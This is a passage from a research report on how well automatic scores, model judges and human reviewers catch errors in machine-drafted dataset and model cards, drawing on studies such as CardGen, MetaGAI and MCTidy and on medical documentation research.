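A simple rule can check a licence better than any of these scores. Arda and colleagues score the ten basic fields with rules that require a close match, instead of using a judge. A rule that compares licence names would mark "CC BY 4.0" wrong if the correct licence were "CC BY-NC 4.0". Their scoring also penalises a model for filling in a field when the paper gives no answer, so it would catch a model that copied the article's licence because the paper didn't state the dataset's.

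As with dataset names, exact matching may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0" for "CC BY-NC 4.0". It also doesn't suit descriptions of how people collected the data, because two correct descriptions can use very different words.

The bigger limitation is that a newly drafted card has no reference to compare it with. ROUGE-L against a reference, completeness and exact matching can help a developer choose a system, but they can't check the card that system writes for a new dataset. Entailment models and judges can still be used, because they need only the source documents.

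Researchers could test whether an automatic judge detects false entries by planting errors. They would take cards with verified licences, replace half of the licences with the one from each dataset's paper, and give the judge the same documents each time. They should report both the share of false licences that the judge rejects and the share of true ones that it accepts, because a judge could catch every error by rejecting every entry.

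## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Reviewers can rate how good a card seems or look for the evidence behind each entry, and they find different mistakes with each method. The table shows what a reviewer could notice about the four wrong entries on the ferry card, depending on the materials available.

| Wrong entry | Outsider with only the card | Outsider with the paper and README | One of the dataset's makers |
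|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 as the licence | Nothing looks wrong | The README gives CC BY-NC 4.0 | Probably remembers choosing the licence |
| Norwegian annotators | Nothing looks wrong | Neither document mentions nationality | Knows who the annotators were |
| No source for the data | The field is blank, perhaps rightly | The paper names both sources | Knows both sources |
| 48,000 reviews | Nothing looks wrong | Both documents give the same outdated figure | May remember removing 3,000 reviews |

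An outsider who reads both documents carefully could fix three of the four entries, but someone who reads only the card could at best ask about the blank. People ranked or rated whole cards in the human evaluations of CardGen and MetaGAI, while a reviewer checked individual statements in the test of MCTidy.

### Ranking eight cards at a time

Liu and colleagues had two annotators compare eight cards for each of 50 models, with links to each model's paper and GitHub repository. CardGen had drafted seven of the cards with different language models, and a person had written the eighth. The annotators could not see who or what had written a card, and the cards appeared in random order.

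They ranked the eight cards on five criteria, considering how many of the template's 31 questions each card answered satisfactorily. Liu and colleagues then reversed the ranks, so first place earned 8 points and last place 1. The table gives the average scores for four of the eight cards.

| Criterion | Written by a person | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
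| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 6.33 | 5.23 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |
| Reference quality | 6.13 | 6.75 | 5.40 | 4.28 |

The human cards' accuracy score of 6.66 means that they placed 2.34 on average, practically tied with Claude's at 2.44. Neither figure gives the share of correct statements, because a card with ten errors would still rank first if the other seven cards had more. Liu and colleagues cite the human cards' higher scores on accuracy and reference quality as evidence that all the models hallucinate to some degree. They are probably right, but ranks can't establish it, and Claude scored higher than people on reference quality.

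The human-written cards ranked near last on completeness but first on accuracy, so the annotators evidently didn't count unanswered questions as inaccurate. These cards also had less text that could be wrong, averaging about 700 words in the test set, compared with 4,024 for GPT-3.5's. Hugging Face staff had written them for models whose developers had not provided a card, so the comparison doesn't measure how accurate a developer's own card would be.

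Answering every question for every card and criterion would take 31 × 8 × 5 = 1,240 yes-or-no judgements per model, or 62,000 for all 50 models. The four systems with published card lengths wrote a combined total of about 20,000 words per model. Few people could check that many statements against a paper, so the rankings are probably based on quicker judgements.

The annotators often ranked the cards similarly, but not consistently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Some of the agreement may come from easy cases such as Llama 2 7B, which scored only 1.84 on accuracy. Two annotators can agree that a card ranks last without having noticed the same mistakes in it, or any mistakes in the card they ranked first.

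All these results are for model cards. Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation of the dataset cards that CardGen drafted. For datasets, people checked only whether the system had identified the right paper and repository links, which it had in 99.7% of cases on a test set of 300 cards.

### Two raters with different standards

For MetaGAI, Zhang and colleagues had two doctoral students in natural language processing rate the cards for 50 datasets and 50 models from 1 to 5, on the same five criteria the model judges used. The students first studied a detailed rubric and practice examples, and they didn't know which system had produced each card. The published averages combine dataset and model cards.

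| Version of the card | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by GPT-OSS-20B | 4.475 | 3.669 | 0.806 |
| Edited by Mistral-3-14B-Instruct | 4.355 | 3.799 | 0.556 |
| Drafted by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from the paper alone | 4.358 | 3.456 | 0.902 |
| Unedited draft by a small model | 3.709 | 2.966 | 0.743 |

In one place, Zhang and colleagues give the human rating of the edited cards as 4.41, which matches the first annotator's average for the two editors, GPT-OSS and Mistral. They also report the average of both annotators, which is about 4.07 for GPT-OSS and 4.08 for Mistral.

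Both annotators preferred the edited cards to the unedited drafts, but they disagreed about how good the cards were. The second annotator rated the cards edited by GPT-OSS slightly lower than the first rated the unedited drafts. If a project required an average rating of 3.7 before publication, the first annotator would have passed the unedited drafts and the second would have rejected the cards edited by GPT-OSS.

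The two annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.44, so they shared only about 19% of their variance. The second annotator may have been stricter, but a constant difference in strictness would not explain the weak correlation, because it would leave the order of the cards unchanged. Part of this agreement may come from the easy distinction between edited and unedited cards, so the annotators might agree even less about which of the edited cards were the worst.

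The main problem with using ratings to find errors is that they don't record what the reviewer noticed. Suppose one person gives the ferry card an average of 4.4 and another gives it 3.7. The second person may have spotted the false licence, or may have missed it and found the descriptions too vague. Averaging the two ratings gives 4.05, which doesn't help correct the card.

Lists of errors would be more useful, and their overlap would give a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is:

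N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one reviewer lists six errors, the other lists five, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 (6 × 5 ÷ 3). The reviewers have together found eight different errors, so about two remain. This assumes that they worked independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Both reviewers could miss an incorrect licence copied from the paper, which would make the estimate too low.

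The disagreement also affects how far to trust the reference cards, which Mistral edited. The first annotator rated the drafts Qwen wrote from the paper alone as highly as these cards, but the second rated the drafts 0.34 points lower. So the reference cards are better than the drafts they are used to mark only if the second annotator is right.

For the AdaQE-CG system, Zhang and colleagues had six students prepare reference cards for 600 datasets and 600 models. The students consulted the Hugging Face pages and the papers, but they also saw a structured card generated by a language model. Anyone who starts from a machine draft may keep its mistakes, and two people given the same draft may keep the same ones.

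Two students' entries for a field counted as consistent if their BERTScore was above 0.8. A false licence can be very similar to the true one by that measure, so the agreement check could have missed such an error. Even by this measure, agreement was lower for dataset cards (0.806) than for model cards (0.939). In the final evaluation, model judges preferred AdaQE-CG's dataset cards to human-written ones, while human evaluators ranked the system second among all the methods.

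### A checklist for lost and added statements

Because MCTidy only reorganises an existing model card, the original contains everything that should be in the result. This makes it possible to check for both omissions and additions. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, the researchers did this for 48 cards:

1. GPT-4o-mini split each original card into statements containing one piece of information. For example, it would split a sentence describing Stable Diffusion as a text-to-image model that produces realistic images from any text into three statements.
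2. Two of the researchers corrected these checklists in three rounds. The median checklist had 69 items.
3. One researcher compared the reorganised card with the checklist and marked each item as present, partly missing or missing.
4. The same researcher looked for statements in the reorganised card that were not on the checklist, then removed or corrected them.

The third step makes omissions easier to notice by having the reviewer look for listed facts one at a time. A reviewer with "the data includes an older collection of complaints" on the list would look for it in the ferry card, but might never think to do so otherwise.

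The paper reports that MCTidy kept a median of 93.8% of a card's checklist items in full and 1.6% in part, with a median of 4.5% missing. On a checklist of 69 items, that would be about 65 kept in full, one kept in part and three missing. The worst card retained only 47.9%, so it isn't safe to skip the check even though the median is high.

Some of the text MCTidy dropped was unimportant, such as a request to cite the model that appeared just before the citation, but other losses would matter to users. For example, it dropped the advice in one speech model's card to add commas to create pauses.

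The researcher found hallucinated or misinterpreted content in 147 sections, which the paper gives as both 10.1% and 10.2% of 1,440 sections. Its table has 32 sections for each of 48 cards, or 1,536 in total, which would make the rate 9.6%. MCTidy often added groups such as businesses and educators to the list of intended users. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as though it were information about the model.

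The count includes only what the reviewer noticed. If 210 sections were affected, a reviewer who caught 70% of them would have found 147. A second person's independent check of some of the cards would have given an estimate of how many the reviewer missed.

The method would need changes before anyone could use it on a dataset card drafted from a paper. Most sentences in a paper don't belong in a card, so someone would first have to decide which facts each field should contain. GPT-4o-mini could make a first list, and people had to edit only a small share of the text in its checklists for MCTidy. But even a small edit can be important. If the list leaves out a restriction on commercial use, a reviewer who relies on it may not notice that the card omits it too.

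### Is it enough to check the riskiest sections?

The MCTidy researchers argue that minimal human oversight is enough if it focuses on the sections where hallucinations were most common. Those were intended users and ethical considerations, each with hallucinations in 15 cards. The table shows how much a perfect reviewer would find by checking sections in order from most to least affected.

| Sections checked, worst first | Share of the template | Affected sections found |
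|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 30 of 147 (20%) |
| 7 | 22% | 68 of 147 (46%) |
| 12 | 38% | 93 of 147 (63%) |
| 19 | 59% | 121 of 147 (82%) |
| 32 | 100% | 147 of 147 (100%) |

Reviewers could reasonably start with the two worst sections, which make up 6% of the template but 20% of the affected sections. Checking them should find about three times as many affected sections as checking two at random. Most corrections were also small, and the researchers describe the additions as usually vague rather than technical. A program could catch many of the ethics errors by looking for text copied from the template.

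But a reviewer who stopped there would miss 80% of the affected sections, including some that cover facts readers rely on. The researcher found hallucinated or misinterpreted content about the model's developer in eight cards, the training datasets in five and the licence in four. A vague claim that educators might use a model does less harm than a wrong licence, so the number of errors in a section is a poor guide to its importance. The table is also optimistic because the worst sections were chosen after the results were known, and the order could differ on another set of cards.

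The test of GPT-3.5 on 12 data papers provides stronger support for selective checking, since five fields contained about two-thirds of the wrong answers. However, these were fields such as the licence and the place and time of collection, so a reviewer who followed MCTidy's advice to concentrate on intended uses and ethics would have checked the wrong fields. Correcting every error in the right five fields would still have left 17 errors, or about 1.4 per card.

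A language model can also reduce the reviewers' work by flagging suspicious entries for them to check. MCTidy had three models vote on whether each section contained text that belonged elsewhere, and two people reviewed the sections that the majority flagged. They confirmed 28 and rejected 10, so the flags were usually right. They didn't review the other sections, so we don't know how much misplaced text the models missed.

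Flags can also change where reviewers look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of automated code review, cites a controlled experiment in which expert programmers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to certain places and helped them find more minor problems, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save time. On a dataset card, a long list of flags on vague phrases could similarly distract a reviewer from a neatly worded false licence.

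### Evidence from other machine-written documents

No one appears to have published an experiment that planted errors in dataset cards and measured what share of the errors reviewers found, or one that compared a dataset's makers with outsiders on the same drafts. Makers know facts that no document contains, but they may read quickly because the subject is familiar. Outsiders have to look things up and may notice explanations that make sense only to the makers.

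In the closest test on real datasets, by Kim and colleagues, lawyers searched for licences and sources without a draft. They did much worse on sources than on licences, so experts can evidently miss a source even when they are looking for one.

Planted errors are more common in research on peer review, although the reviewers in these tests are language models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) covers 145 errors. One type changes a number in one place, such as a speed-up of 2.25 times that becomes 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results. Another reverses a statement about a dataset, such as by claiming that the researchers trained and tested a system on the same split. Both contradict something elsewhere in the paper, but a false entry on a dataset card usually contradicts a different document, which a reviewer has to open to find the error.

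Planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of 50 contradictions a language model had inserted into papers did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Planting errors in short fields would largely avoid this problem, because "CC BY 4.0" reads as naturally as "CC BY-NC 4.0". An experimenter could plant an omission by deleting one of the ferry dataset's two sources.

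People have reviewed machine-written documents more often in medicine. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used model-written drafts to write discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false procedures, but the least experienced left them in.

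Five of the six reviewers caught the error, a detection rate of 83%, but this was only one error. With so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Experience may have made the difference, although one physician's mistake isn't enough evidence to establish that.

The omissions are harder to interpret. The researchers found that 21 of 36 notes the same physicians had written by hand left out the same items, and they suggest that the missing details were not very important. Yet the other 15 notes did include them, and a detail that people often leave out may still matter. For example, many dataset makers omit known biases from their cards.

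*For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in dataset cards may be harder to catch, because a plausible but incorrect licence doesn't look wrong in its sentence, as a misheard word often does. According to the paper, omissions may also be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

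Everyday reviewing varies much more than one might expect from a test. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use automated note-taking, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% correct nearly all of it, while 16% correct a tenth or less. A survey can't show whether those who correct little get better drafts or check them less carefully.

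The evidence on how dataset maintainers would respond if a platform offered them complete drafts is also indirect. Hugging Face's Librarian Bot proposes only a language tag, and an owner may accept a tag without checking it. Some hospitals have offered clinicians drafted replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Maintainers who have left their cards empty for years might also ignore drafts, or accept them unread.

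#### Why a draft can make checking harder

People tend to give too much weight to automatic suggestions, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that use software-checking tools, summarises the research on people. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Accepting the ferry card's false licence would be an error of commission. Failing to look for the older collection of complaints because the draft doesn't mention it would be an error of omission.

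The same research found that people rely less on a system's answer if they decide on their own first. A reviewer could therefore read the README and write down the dataset's licence before opening the draft. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for a few fields where a mistake would be serious.

The other remedy is to make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. Explanations can increase people's reliance on a wrong answer, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. A quotation with a page number should help more than a paragraph of reasoning, if the reviewer reads the text around it. *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (2026), a paper on tools that check documentation, notes that design choices can strengthen or weaken automation bias. A button that accepts all 23 entries at once would probably strengthen it.

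### How many errors survive a review?

A simple calculation shows how much difference a reviewer could make. If a card has F fields, the model gets a share a of them right, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors, the expected number left is:

errors left = F × (1 − a) × (1 − c)

GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 81.21% on 23 fields, or about 4.3 errors per card (23 × 0.1879). Nobody has measured what share of errors reviewers catch in dataset cards. If a reviewer caught 50% of them, about 2.2 would remain, compared with 1.3 at 70% and 0.4 at 90%. A newer model would probably make fewer errors to begin with.

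Reviewed cards average 1.3 errors, but some would have none. Based on GPT-3.5's accuracy on each field, and assuming that errors occur independently, about one card in four would be entirely correct after review, compared with about one in a thousand without it. Review is therefore very worthwhile, but most reviewed cards would still contain a mistake.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. GPT-3.5 would get about 18.7 of the 23 entries right. If the reviewer wrongly changed 5% of those, that would add about 0.9 errors and bring the total to 2.2. A test that counts only the errors reviewers catch would not detect these added errors.

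A second reviewer who independently caught 70% of the 1.3 remaining errors would leave about 0.4. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors. For example, if both search the ferry paper for "CC BY 4.0" and stop when they find it on the first page, both will approve the wrong licence.
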